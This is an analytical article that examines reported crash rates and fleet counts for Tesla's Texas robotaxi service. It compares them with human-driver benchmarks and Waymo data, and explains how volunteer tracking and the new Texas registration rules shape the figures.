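Lambert's sum also included all of the crashes but only the paid miles, which inflates Tesla's crash rate. Taxis drive without passengers to pick-ups, chargers and depots, and the Standing General Order covers crashes on those trips too. If the cars drove one empty mile for every two paid ones, 600,000 paid miles would mean 900,000 miles in total, and the ratio would be about 3.6. The overestimate of paid miles and the omission of empty ones may roughly cancel out, in which case Lambert's result would be close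 to right, partly by accident.

### Different crashes on different roads

Tesla estimated the minor collisions in its benchmark instead of counting them. It first calculated a rate of one major collision every 699,000 miles, using the total miles driven in the country and a government estimate of how many vehicles are involved in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle has to be towed. Tesla's own cars, when driven manually, have about three minor collisions for every major one, and Tesla assumed that the same ratio holds for everybody.

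Tesla's cars detect collisions with their own sensors and report them automatically. According to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a major collision is usually one that sets off an airbag or a similar single-use device. A minor collision is a lesser impact that the car still registers. Under NHTSA's order, by contrast, any damage makes a crash reportable if the automated car struck something. Some of the 14 crashes, most likely the two reversing crashes at 1 and 2 mph, may have been too gentle for the sensors in an ordinary customer's Tesla to record as collisions. Without those two, the ratio drops from 4.0 to 3.4. Leaving out all seven crashes at between 1 and 8 mph would halve it to 2.0, but that is surely too generous to Tesla, since one of the seven led to the reported hospitalisation.

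Another of Tesla's figures suggests that the difference in definitions is large. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* reports Tesla's claim that owners using FSD drive about 1.5 million miles between minor collisions. On Lambert's figures, the robotaxis crashed 26 times as often, although they ran related software and had a trained employee watching. Part of that gap must come from the roads, since owners often use FSD on highways. Drivers at the wheel can also do more to avoid a crash than a monitor in the passenger seat. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of it, whereas NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. Still, it is hard to explain a 26-fold gap without supposing that the two counts include very different kinds of collisions.

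Lambert's benchmark also depends on the type of road. The 229,000-mile figure covers all American driving, including long highway trips on which collisions are rare, while the robotaxis spent most of their time on city streets. Koopman quotes Tesla's figures of one major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and one every 505,000 miles elsewhere. Using Tesla's benchmark for minor collisions away from highways, one every 178,000 miles, lowers the ratio to 3.1. That benchmark may still be too strict because it includes quiet suburban and rural roads, though some of the robotaxis' trips did use highways.

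Here is how the ratio changes with the benchmark and with the mileage:

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Ratio at 800,000 miles | Ratio at 600,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Tesla's minor collisions, all roads | 229,000 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Crashes including unreported ones | 200,000 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Tesla's minor collisions, non-highway | 178,000 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

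Tesla has since revised its national figure for major collisions to one every 660,000 miles, as Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports. If the figure for minor collisions changed in proportion, Lambert's ratio would be 3.8 instead of 4.0, a trivial difference compared with the others.

The benchmark unfairly favors Tesla in one respect. Koopman points out that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars must have. He was objecting to Tesla's use of the average to promote FSD, but the point also applies here. A fleet of new Model Ys should crash less often than the national average even with ordinary drivers.

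Tesla's supporters also object that the company was not to blame for some of the crashes. Lambert conceded this. The Tesla was stationary in four of the 14, and without them the ratio would be 2.9. But Tesla's benchmark also includes crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which a driver was hit while waiting at a red light, so removing such crashes only from the robotaxis' record would bias the comparison in Tesla's favor. A stationary car can also be at fault if it stopped suddenly or in a foolish place. The $1,000 rule has also already excluded many of the most minor collisions caused by other vehicles. The stationary crashes should stay in the count, though without the narratives we can learn little from them about how well the software drives.

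### The same sum applied to Waymo

Waymo is a useful test of Lambert's method because researchers have measured its safety more carefully. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* divided Waymo's total crashes by its total mileage in late 2025 and got one crash every 98,600 miles. Compared with Tesla's benchmark of one crash every 229,000 miles for human drivers, that would mean Waymo's cars crash 2.3 times as often as people.

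Waymo's studies make a better comparison, and they find that its cars crash less often than people do. They focus on outcomes that companies and police both record fairly consistently, such as injuries and airbag deployments, rather than on every scrape. The human figures come from crash records in the places where Waymo operates, limited to similar vehicles and roads. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for injuries that people do not report to the police. It counts crashes regardless of fault, both for its own cars and for human drivers. Koopman, who dismissed Tesla's safety report as "marketing puffery", described Waymo's human benchmark as much more nuanced. At the time, Waymo was claiming 79 per cent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment.

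Waymo has since claimed larger reductions in crashes. Smart Cities Dive reported that by March 2026 its cars had driven 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel, with 94 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The 94 per cent may refer only to serious injuries, because in February Electrek cited reductions of 80 per cent for all injury crashes and 91 per cent for serious ones. In September Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

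Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is more convincing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer for Waymo. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception, so results from other cities may not apply to the streets where Tesla's cars were driving.

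The crude method thus puts Waymo's crash rate at more than twice that of human drivers, while the institute puts it at about a third. The studies cover different periods and miles, but a sevenfold gap is too big for that to be the main reason. A count of everything a company must report to NHTSA is not comparable with the usual figures for human drivers. There is no good reason to assume that Tesla's ratio is too high by the same factor, which would make its robotaxis safer than human drivers. Five of Tesla's 14 crashes were with fixed objects, such as a pole or a tree, which are hard to blame on another driver.

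So the fourfold figure cannot show that Tesla's robotaxis were more dangerous than people. The crash rate behind it is better evidence that they did worse than Waymo's, since both companies report under the same order. One crash every 57,000 miles is 1.7 times Waymo's rate, and with the corrected mileage of 600,000, Tesla's rate is 2.3 times Waymo's. Waymo's total probably also includes many minor collisions from before June 2025 that companies no longer have to report, which would make the real gap wider. Waymo also had no monitors in its cars to prevent crashes.

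A comparison within Austin would be better still, but the available numbers do not allow it. Lambert noted that Waymo had 51 incidents there in the same database and had driven "orders of magnitude more miles." Gioino puts Waymo's Austin mileage at 6.34 million through September 2025, about 25 times Tesla's total a month later, which is a big difference but not several orders of magnitude. Dividing 6.34 million by 51 would give one crash every 124,000 miles, but NHTSA's current file begins in June 2025 and Waymo drove many of those miles before then.

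No one could yet have applied Waymo's method to Tesla either, because only two of the 14 crashes involved a reported injury. The 95 per cent interval for the expected number of such crashes runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the service could be much safer than human drivers or considerably more dangerous.

### The effect of the monitors

Electrek later confirmed from Tesla's updated reports that a safety monitor was present in every crash through March 2026. Lambert argued that this made the record even worse than it looked, because the monitors had probably prevented other crashes. He is very likely right that the software alone would have had more than 14 crashes over the same distance. Joe Tegtmeyer's encounter with the train in July 2025 may be an example of a crash that a monitor prevented.

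Nobody outside Tesla can say how many more crashes there would have been without the monitors because, as ArenaEV noted, the company had not released data on how often they stepped in to prevent one. The monitors may also have caused some crashes. If a monitor stops the car suddenly, another vehicle can hit it from behind, and if a monitor takes over and hits something within 30 seconds, the crash still goes into NHTSA's database for automated driving. These cases would have to be surprisingly common to outweigh the crashes that monitors prevented.

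Lambert found it worrying that Tesla started public rides without monitors in late January, just after four crashes in half a month. The Tesla was moving at 4 mph or less in all four, so they are poor evidence that the cars endangered lives. But the crash rate also gives little reason to think the cars were ready to drive alone, because a rate recorded with monitors aboard doesn't measure how often the monitors had to intervene.

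The figure may not apply to the cars without monitors, whose crash rate might have been higher or lower than that of the rest of the fleet. Those cars lacked a safeguard, but Tesla ran only a handful of them, in a limited part of the city, and could choose where and when to send them out.

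## March 2026: how the count fell from eight cars to four

On 13 March, Jalopnik wrote that the number of these driverless cars had "maxed out at a whole eight vehicles" on Robotaxi Tracker. At least four of them had gone unreported for 30 days, so Jalopnik inferred that only four were left. Its headline used the word "appears" in describing the cut to the fleet. The article gave no other evidence of a drop, such as a statement from Tesla or accounts from riders.

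If at least four cars were missing, people were still reporting at most four. "Only four" was therefore the highest count the tracker's data supported, although there could have been others nobody had identified.

By 13 March, the missing cars had gone at least 30 days without a report, so they were last reported on or before 11 February. That was within about three weeks of 22 January, when public rides without a monitor began. Whatever happened to the cars may well have happened a month before the article appeared.

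### Cumulative and active counts

The figure of eight was a cumulative count of every car that anyone had identified as unsupervised. The figure of four was an active count, limited to cars that people had reported in the previous 30 days. A comment dated 7 March in *Tracking Tesla's Progress on Autonomy and Robotics* (2026), a thread on an investors' forum, supports this reading. Citing Robotaxi Tracker, the commenter wrote that Tesla had "added 8 unsupervised" cars and that only one was still in operation.

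Jalopnik's figures do not show that eight cars ever ran at the same time, or that Tesla reduced the fleet. Eight is a cumulative count, which can never fall, while four is the number of active cars. If Tesla ran four cars without monitors in January and replaced them with four others in February, the cumulative count would be eight and the active count four, with four cars on the road throughout. The figures fit that case as well as they fit a fleet of eight that Tesla cut in half.

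Tesla was replacing cars. In January, Electrek noted that the tracker identifies "new" robotaxis by licence plate, and that most recent additions seemed to be new Model Ys with added hardware that Tesla was bringing in to update the fleet. Each replacement adds one to the cumulative count without adding a car to the service.

The same comparison would make it look as if Tesla had cut its whole Austin fleet by more than half, from 89 cars to 37. According to the comment of 7 March, 89 robotaxis had entered service in Austin, and 45 of them had run within the last month. Jalopnik's total of 37, six days later, must also be a count of active cars. The share of cars that had disappeared was about the same with or without monitors. That comparison is slightly generous to Tesla, because some of the 89 dated from the summer of 2025 and had had months to retire, while the eight cars without monitors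 had been carrying the public for seven weeks at most.

In late April, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up* gave a cumulative total of 25 unsupervised cars in three Texas cities. Electrek added later that month that about 17 had been active in the previous seven days. By Jalopnik's method, the difference would be a cut of eight cars, but Electrek at first took the figures as a sign of growth. It withdrew that reading in late May, when the tracker's chart showed a decline.

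The mistake can also make Tesla's fleet look larger than it is. Voronoi's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Fleet Is Nearly 100 Cars in One City* reported about 97 vehicles in operation in Austin ten months after the launch, but that total included every car logged since June 2025. Counts of active cars at the end of March were around 40.

### How Robotaxi Tracker identifies cars

Ethan McKanna, the Texas A&M student who built Robotaxi Tracker, started with waiting times, from which he could only guess how many cars were running. The site's count of individual cars depends on volunteers. Its *Methodology*, in the version dated 11 April 2026, describes the process.

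To report a robotaxi sighting, a person signs in and submits the car's licence plate, at least one photograph, its colours and the area where they saw it. An administrator checks that the plate has a valid format, that the photographs look authentic and that the car is not already on the list. Once the administrator approves the car, it gets a "first spotted" date. The site then deletes the photographs for privacy, so outsiders cannot check old entries.

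Each car also has a "last spotted" date, the date of its most recent reported sighting or trip. A new sighting needs another photograph, a trip needs a screenshot or photograph, and administrators review both. A car can therefore drive around Austin every day and still go "unseen" if nobody reports it. The opposite error is also possible, because the site's mileage estimates treat a car as active until 30 days after its last report. A car that Tesla retired on 1 March could still count as active on 30 March.

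The site separates "rider vehicles", which the public can book, from test vehicles. Test vehicles include prototypes of the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, as well as cars that engineers use to try out software and driverless cars that Tesla has not yet opened to the public. The distinction makes a big difference to the total, because the tracker had recorded 25 Cybercabs in Austin, none of them in service, according to the comment of 7 March.

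Administrators classify the cars by visible markings, body style or sources they consider reliable. A Cybercab is easy to identify by its distinctive shape, but an empty Model Y is harder to classify because it could be on its way to a customer or on a test run. One or two of the eight may have been test cars that never carried the public, though the only evidence for this is the difficulty of telling them apart.

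The *Methodology* does not explain how a plate is labelled "unsupervised", and the label can go out of date. In August McKanna said cars previously marked as supervised were giving unsupervised rides, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. In March, a car could also have kept the "unsupervised" label after Tesla put a monitor back in it.

Robotaxi Tracker warns that its figures are not official totals and "may significantly undercount the actual fleet size". This proved true in August. The site was showing 28 active unsupervised cars in six markets when McKanna, who had noticed that some of its figures were lagging, revised the sources behind them. He then counted 54 in Austin alone. Tesla was expanding at the time, so the old figures were not wrong by the whole difference, but The Next Web attributed part of the jump to better data.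 (McKanna had spent that summer as an intern with Tesla's Robotaxi team, which readers of the August figures should know. The March count came before the internship.)

### What waiting times can show

The tracker's other source is Tesla's own app, which shows customers an estimated waiting time before they book. Landymore's *The Number of Robotaxis Tesla Is Actually Running Will Make You Snort* quotes McKanna describing the system as it worked in December 2025. Every five minutes, a server checked the waiting time at about ten points in each of Tesla's two service areas. McKanna counted the service as available at a point if the app returned a time, and as unavailable if it returned "high service demand" or an error.

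By April the site was using these times to estimate how many cars were active. It takes the median wait at each point over the last 30 minutes and trims extreme values. It then converts each wait into a distance, using an assumed speed and an allowance for roads that do not run straight. A six-minute wait means a car is probably within about six minutes' drive.

The site then calculates the smallest number of cars that could explain all the waits. If the app shows a six-minute wait at three neighbouring points downtown, one car could explain all three. If it also shows six minutes at a point half an hour away, there must be a second car. The site calculates a low and a high figure for this minimum and publishes their geometric mean. If the two figures were 2 and 8, the published estimate would be 4, the square root of 2 × 8.

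The fleet could be larger than even the high figure. Five cars parked on the same corner produce much the same waiting time as one, so the method cannot detect the other four. It also ignores points where the app offers no ride, although there may be cars nearby that are all busy. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check* reported in February that rides had been available for only 19 per cent of operating hours over the previous two days. When availability is that low, the estimate depends on a small part of the data.

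The site also estimates how many cars are idle. Very short waits count most, on the reasoning that a car still carrying a passenger can't be relied on to arrive within two or three minutes. The formula gives the shortest wait a weight of 70 per cent and the average wait 30 per cent, then scales the result by the number of points with service. In the site's example, 12 points with a shortest wait of two minutes and an average of five give about four idle cars. The weights and scaling are reasonable guesses, but the *Methodology* reports no test of them against a fleet of known size.

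Neither estimate could have confirmed Jalopnik's figure, because the app quotes a waiting time for the whole service, whether or not the car that comes has a monitor in it. The only evidence for four unsupervised cars was the list of plates and the dates when people last reported them.

### The chance of missing four running cars

Suppose that all eight cars were still running in March, and that reports of each one arrived at random and independently of the others. If people reported each car once a month on average, the chance that a particular car would go 30 days without a report is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. About three of the eight would then be missing from the active count at any time, and four or more would be missing about a third of the time. The result changes quickly as reports become more frequent:

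| Average reports per car per month | Chance that a given car goes unseen for 30 days | Chance that four or more of eight go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 33% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 2% | Less than 0.001% |

Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* does not give the rate of reports, but two forum posts allow rough estimates. The 7 March commenter calculated from daily sightings that it took about 28 days to be 95 per cent sure that all active cars had been seen. If that meant 95 per cent for each car separately, people were reporting each car about three times in 28 days. If it meant a 95 per cent chance of having seen all of about 45 cars, they were reporting each car nearly seven times in that period. The commenter called these "quick calculations", and most of the cars they covered had monitors.

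A later post in *Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026*, apparently from the middle of the year, counts 342 unsupervised rides on the tracker in 90 days and about 28 license plates on unsupervised cars in Austin. That is about four logged rides per car per month, or more if some of the 28 had already stopped running. The rate could easily have been lower in February, because the process described in April required riders to submit each trip with a screenshot, while by August most of the tracker's data came from riders whose trips were logged automatically.

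It is hard to say whether people reported the unsupervised cars more or less often than the rest. Enthusiasts most wanted to find these cars, and could look for them in the small corridor along South Congress Avenue and Lamar Street where, Electrek reported, they operated. But customers travelling elsewhere in Austin could not get one. The service also stopped when it rained, which left no trips to report.

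The assumption that reports arrive independently is probably wrong, which makes long gaps more likely. McKanna said he often got the same car several times. If a rider logs three trips in one car on one afternoon, the tracker gains three reports but only one date on which the car was seen. If a car's three monthly reports always came in a single batch, it would go unseen as often as a car with one report a month, and the chance of missing four of the eight cars would be back to one in three.

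Tesla could also have withdrawn fewer than four cars while others were running but went unreported. If Tesla had retired two of the eight and people reported each of the other six an average of twice a month, the chance that at least four of the original eight would be missing is about 19 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent if all eight were still running. If the reporting rate was anywhere near the forum estimates, missed sightings alone are unlikely to explain all four absences, and at least some of the cars had probably stopped carrying the public or were doing so very rarely. But the rate for those weeks is too uncertain to show that all four had stopped.

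### Other counts from the same month

Other counts of the unsupervised cars in March ranged from one, in the forum comment of 7 March, to nine. At the end of the month, Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026) gave a range of four to eight, based on sightings posted on social media. Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Hits 10 Unsupervised Model Ys* (2026), a post on a Tesla accessory seller's website, reported that the number had fluctuated between four and nine in late March.

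| Date | Source | Unsupervised cars | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | *Tracking Tesla's Progress on Autonomy and Robotics* | 1 | "Still in operation", with no window given |
| 13 March | Jalopnik | 4 at most | Reported within 30 days |
| Late March | Basenor | 4 to 9 | Said to be running "at any given time" |
| 31 March | Electrek | 4 to 8 | Running without a monitor, from social media sightings |

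The four measurements are not independent. The first two come from the same tracker, which probably relies on many of the same people who post sightings on social media. Basenor cites the 13 March report for its low figure, and Electrek's could come from there too.

The commenter reported one active car on 7 March, and Jalopnik reported four on 13 March. If both used a 30-day window, up to three cars that had been missing for a month reappeared in those six days, and the active count was rising when Jalopnik reported a fall. More likely, the commenter used a shorter window, which could explain the entire difference. For example, a car last seen on 20 February would be inactive on 7 March by a seven-day count but active by a 30-day count.

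Sightings can't fully support Basenor's phrase "at any given time", because people would have had to report all nine cars at about the same hour to show that they were running at once. Electrek wrote that there were fewer than a dozen unsupervised cars in total and that only a few operated at the same time. That description is safer and fits a small pool of cars that Tesla sent out in turn.

Active counts for the whole Austin fleet also varied. Electrek gave about 42 in mid-February, the forum comment 45 on 7 March, Jalopnik 37 on 13 March, and Electrek 37 to 42 at the end of the month. The swing of eight cars in a week drew little attention in a fleet of about 40, though it was as large as the entire unsupervised fleet.

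Whatever happened in February, the number of unsupervised cars soon recovered. Basenor reported ten on 8 April and called it the highest confirmed count so far. Electrek later wrote, based on the tracker's chart, that the unsupervised fleet peaked in late March or early April, two or three weeks after Jalopnik described it as cut in half.

### Why cars might have disappeared

Tesla did not confirm or explain the reported drop. Jalopnik printed no comment from the company and did not mention asking for one. Wheelfront, a car site that retold Jalopnik's story, pointed out that Tesla had closed its press office years earlier. There was no official count to check the report against until 28 May, when Tesla had to register its Texas fleet with the state, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

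The most serious possibility is that Tesla withdrew cars for safety reasons. A crash is unlikely to have been the cause, because a monitor was aboard in every crash that Tesla reported through March. But Tesla does not have to report near misses, and it could have acted on one of those or on a fault that its engineers found. Jalopnik noted that FSD had again failed to stop at an active railway crossing, which would be reason enough to keep cars off the road. By 31 March, however, Tesla had enlarged the area in which the cars could run without a monitor. It probably would not have done this after finding a dangerous fault in February unless it had fixed the fault first.

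Tesla may also have taken cars out of service to test new software. Riders cannot book a test car, so trip reports for those cars would stop and the tracker's count would fall as it did. The count would also have fallen if Tesla kept the cars parked because they were too cautious and got stuck, the problem Musk described in April. Neither Jalopnik nor Electrek connects the drop to a particular software release, so this remains a guess.

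Repairs could explain the absence of one car, or perhaps two, but four of the eight cars would probably have needed to share a fault for repairs to keep them all off the road for more than a month. Replacement is more plausible, since Electrek had already noticed new Model Ys with extra hardware joining the fleet. If Tesla moved its unsupervised service to newer cars, new plates would replace the old ones in the reports, and the cumulative count would rise even if the number of cars on the road stayed the same.

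Tesla could also have put monitors back in the cars. Some evidence for this comes from Electrek, which reported in late January that monitors were back in the car on the vast majority of rides. In February it wrote that the unsupervised rides had "vanished from the tracker" within a week of the announcement. That was slightly overstated, since the same article mentions that David Moss got one after 58 rides, but the timing fits this explanation.

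This explanation is hard to reconcile with how the tracker records sightings. According to the *Methodology*, any report of a car updates its "last spotted" date, whether or not a monitor is inside. A return to ordinary service with monitors can therefore explain why the four cars were missing for 30 days only if nobody reported them after the change, or if the site kept a separate record of unsupervised sightings that the *Methodology* doesn't mention.

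Bad weather is a less likely explanation. Electrek noted that Austin has more than 80 rainy days a year and that the service shuts down in the rain. But rain would have stopped every car for a few hours or days, and it can't explain why four disappeared for a month while people kept reporting the others.

The simplest explanation is that Tesla had a small pool of cars, ran only a few at a time on a few streets, and changed which ones it used. Some cars would then have gone unreported for a month because Tesla had replaced or parked them, or because they ran too seldom for anyone to notice. This fits the low availability in February, the scattered counts in March and the ten cars in April, without assuming that Tesla suddenly decided to scale back. A pause for safety reasons is also possible, but nobody has produced direct evidence of one.

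### How the claim hardened

Jalopnik described the cut cautiously in its headline ("appears") and second paragraph ("suggesting"), but in the final paragraph it treated the cut as established, asking what it means that Tesla's unsupervised fleet was "cut in half".

Wheelfront's article also became less cautious as it went on. It opens by describing four cars as "apparently still operating", and it says the fleet "appears to be contracting". Later it interprets "shrinking the unsupervised fleet from eight cars to four" as "a quiet retreat" and says Tesla has not explained "the reduction". This wording implies that Tesla decided to cut the fleet and had a motive for doing so, but the tracker's data showed neither. Wheelfront did no counting of its own, so its article is not a second source for the drop.

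*Tesla FSD Tracker*, an online digest of news about Tesla's software, left out the caution and described Austin operations as "shrinking to about 4 amid challenges". It also put the unsupervised fleet at about 37, which was the total number of Tesla robotaxis in Austin, most of which had a monitor aboard. Basenor was more careful than either, referring to a report "suggesting the count had dipped to as few as four active unsupervised units", which keeps both the doubt and the word "active".

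## April to August 2026: growth, a second reported fall and the first official count

On 18 April, ten days after Basenor reported a tenth unsupervised car in Austin, Tesla announced that it had opened the service in Dallas and Houston. It posted videos of Model Ys driving there with nobody in the front seats. According to Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026), the company published maps of both service areas but no prices or fleet size.

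Robotaxi Tracker had found two cars in Houston by the following Tuesday. According to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026), they served about 24 square miles of suburbs, nearly 14 miles northwest of the city centre. The Dallas service area was about the same size but included all of downtown. In Austin, about a dozen of the more than 40 robotaxis ran without a monitor.

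The tracker's count of unsupervised cars then rose quickly. Basenor's *Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi Fleet Grows 2.4x in One Month* (2026) reported that it reached 25 on 30 April, with 19 in Austin and three in each of the other cities. The tracker added five of the 25 within hours, but Tesla may have put them on the road days earlier. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Hits 29 Units Across Texas* reported a total of 29 on 3 May. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* reported 39 by the middle of the month, although its figures for the three cities (27, 5 and 6) add up to 38.

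### The reported fall to 20

In late May, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* put the number of active unsupervised cars at 20, down from the 25 Electrek had reported a month earlier. It also reported that Tesla's whole ride-hailing fleet, including the Bay Area cars with a driver, had fallen from 165 to 34.

The report of a drop from 25 to 20 repeats the mistake in the March story by comparing a cumulative count with a seven-day active count. Electrek's seven-day figure in late April was about 17, so the active count had risen by about three. The reported loss of five cars in Austin, from 19 to 14, has the same problem, because the 19 were part of the cumulative 25. Electrek gave no seven-day figure for Austin in April, so its numbers don't show whether the active fleet there grew or shrank.

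The fall from 165 to 34 compares counts over different periods. Electrek had described the 165 in April as cars seen in the last 30 days, while the 34 were cars seen in seven days. Carscoops' *In 2020, Tesla Was Supposed To Have 1 Million Robotaxis* gives a 30-day figure for late May of 92 cars, with 52 in the Bay Area and 33 unsupervised. That leaves seven cars in Texas that still had a monitor.

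With the windows matched, the changes look quite different:

| Cars counted | Late April | Late May |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised, ever identified | 25 | 39 |
| Unsupervised, seen in 7 days | About 17 | 20 |
| Unsupervised, seen in 30 days | 25 at most | 33 |
| All Texas cars, seen in 30 days | 58 | 40 |
| Bay Area cars, seen in 30 days | 107 | 52 |
| All cars, seen in 30 days | 165 | 92 |

The entry "25 at most" comes from the cumulative count, since people cannot have seen more unsupervised cars in April than the tracker had ever identified. The unsupervised fleet therefore grew by at least eight cars on the 30-day measure. The rise from 17 to 20 on the seven-day measure is weaker evidence, because chance could produce that difference.

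Electrek correctly reported that the total had shrunk, and said the 30-day chart it published "still looks terrible". But the cars that disappeared were ones with an employee monitor aboard. In Texas, the number of these cars fell from at least 33 in late April to seven a month later. Tesla may have removed the monitors from some and retired others.

A steady fleet of 33 cars would also produce a count of about 20 in a week. If people reported each car four times a month on average, roughly the rate implied by the mid-year forum post, they would report about 98 per cent of the cars at least once in any 30 days, but only 61 per cent, or 20 of the 33, in any seven.

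The peak that Electrek saw in the tracker's chart in late March or early April does not match the counts published at the time, since 17 and 20 are both higher than the record of ten on 8 April. A decline since then fits the fleet with monitors much better.

Other outlets repeated the comparison or made it more dramatic. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* described the 20 cars as down from a mid-May peak of 39. But Dnistran's *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It's Nowhere Near That* found that the tracker still listed 39 on 29 May, three days after the week that produced the figure of 20. Tesla is very unlikely to have withdrawn 19 cars and restored them all in three days, so the 39 must be cumulative, or at least cover a much longer period than the 20.

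The Bay Area service is harder to judge. Its 30-day count halved, but the seven-day count of nine, which Electrek compared with April's 107, doesn't show how large the service is. Even if people reported each of 52 cars only once in 30 days, an average week would bring reports of about 12 of them. Nine is not far below that, so the low figure may reflect a lack of reports as much as a shrinking service. Dnistran estimated that roughly 580 Teslas were offering rides in San Francisco. If that is roughly correct, the volunteers were seeing less than a tenth of them.

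### The Texas rules

Until May 2026, Texas required little of driverless cars beyond cameras, insurance and the ability to follow traffic laws. In 2025 the state legislature passed *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The department could enforce this from 28 May 2026, 90 days after the final rules took effect. Operating without authorisation is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

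To apply, a company gives its contact details and a description of its vehicles. It must also state that each vehicle:

- can comply with traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has an automated driving system that meets federal law;
- can reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, if that system fails;
- has a Texas registration and title;
- carries the required insurance.

The company also has to give the Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, a plan for emergency crews that covers how to reach the company's support staff, how to move or tow a car safely, and how to tell whether the software is driving.

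Texas can authorise a company without testing its cars. The law requires no crash record, mileage or driving-test results, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles "shall approve" any application that meets the requirements. According to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an authorisation has no fee and no expiry date. An authorised company adds cars to its own list and deletes them itself.

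The department can act against a car that is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury. It must first tell the company what is wrong and allow a reasonable time to fix it. If the company certifies that it has fixed the problem, with an explanation, the process can end there. Otherwise the department can suspend the authorisation or restrict how the car operates, subject to review and a hearing. The law lets the department suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork, but not for running a dangerous car. Police can still enforce traffic law, and a ticket goes to the authorised company when its software is driving. Cities cannot add their own rules.

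On 2 June, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced that the public can look up companies and file complaints on the same website. The website also showed how many vehicles each company had registered, which was more useful for measuring Tesla's fleet.

### Forty-two cars

The first count showed 42 vehicles for Tesla and 577 for Waymo, nearly 14 times as many. Quartz (2026) also lists 317 for Avride, 47 for Nuro and 35 for Amazon's Zoox. Companies that were only testing had registered too, so not all of these vehicles were taxis carrying the public. Tesla's rank behind Avride is therefore less informative than the comparison with Waymo, which was running a large public service in four Texas cities.

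Tesla's official count of 42 cars is close to the volunteer tracker's figures for late May, which were 39 unsupervised cars ever identified and 40 Texas cars of any kind seen in 30 days. It was the first outside check on the volunteers' work. The comparison is a little less clear-cut than it looks, because it is unclear which cars the official count includes. The law requires an authorisation only for trips without a human driver, defined as a person in the car controlling "all or part" of the driving task, which includes monitoring the road. A safety monitor could therefore count as a human driver, in which case Tesla did not have to register cars with monitors. But a monitor in the passenger seat with a stop button arguably controls nothing until they press it, and so is not a driver.

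Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) cites a presentation by Austin officials that put Tesla's fleet in the city at roughly 50 cars and Waymo's at more than 250. The Tesla figure is higher than the 42 cars on the register for the whole state. It is close to CleanTechnica's mid-May figure of 48 rider vehicles in Austin, which includes cars with and without monitors. Tesla may have left monitored cars off the register, or the city may have used an older number.

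A company can also register a car and leave it parked, as EVXL pointed out, and it has 30 days to report changes to its details, so the register is better evidence of how many cars Tesla was prepared to run than of how many were in service on a given day.

By registering, Tesla also certified that its cars could drive at Level 4. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) contrasted this with Tesla's statements to regulators that most of its cars have Level 2 driver assistance, and noted that Tesla had not explained how it reached the new classification. The two positions can both be true because the SAE standard classifies the feature in use. Tesla had drawn the same distinction privately in a November 2025 email that Bloomberg obtained. In it, Tesla's senior regulatory counsel, Casey Blaine, told California officials that the software in its Bay Area taxis, unlike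 the software in Texas, was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver".

Texas did not check the Level 4 claim, and the compatibility does not make it true. EVXL wrote that the certification applied only to the Cybercab, which had not yet entered service. That seems to conflict with the law, which by then required an authorisation for the driverless Model Ys already carrying passengers.

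### Tesla's reasons for going slowly

Tesla gave its fullest explanation on its 22 April earnings call, four days after the Dallas and Houston launches. Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026) records Musk naming "rigorous validation" as the limiting factor. He said Tesla did not want a single accident or injury as the service expanded, and had not had one so far. That claim could be true only of the cars without monitors, since Tesla had already reported two injuries in crashes of monitored cars.

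Musk also saw no sense in deploying robotaxis at large scale when Tesla knew of major software improvements that would make them safer. The Texas cars were running variants of FSD version 14.3, which he called the last piece of the puzzle for unsupervised driving. But Tesla was working on version 15, a complete overhaul of the software's architecture, which he expected by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

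But in the same answer, Musk forecast unsupervised cars in "probably a dozen states or more" later in the year, and said it depended "on what your definition of large scale is". Elluswamy added that expansion would continue on version 14.3 until the new version arrived. Almost any growth short of thousands of cars would have been consistent with what they told investors.

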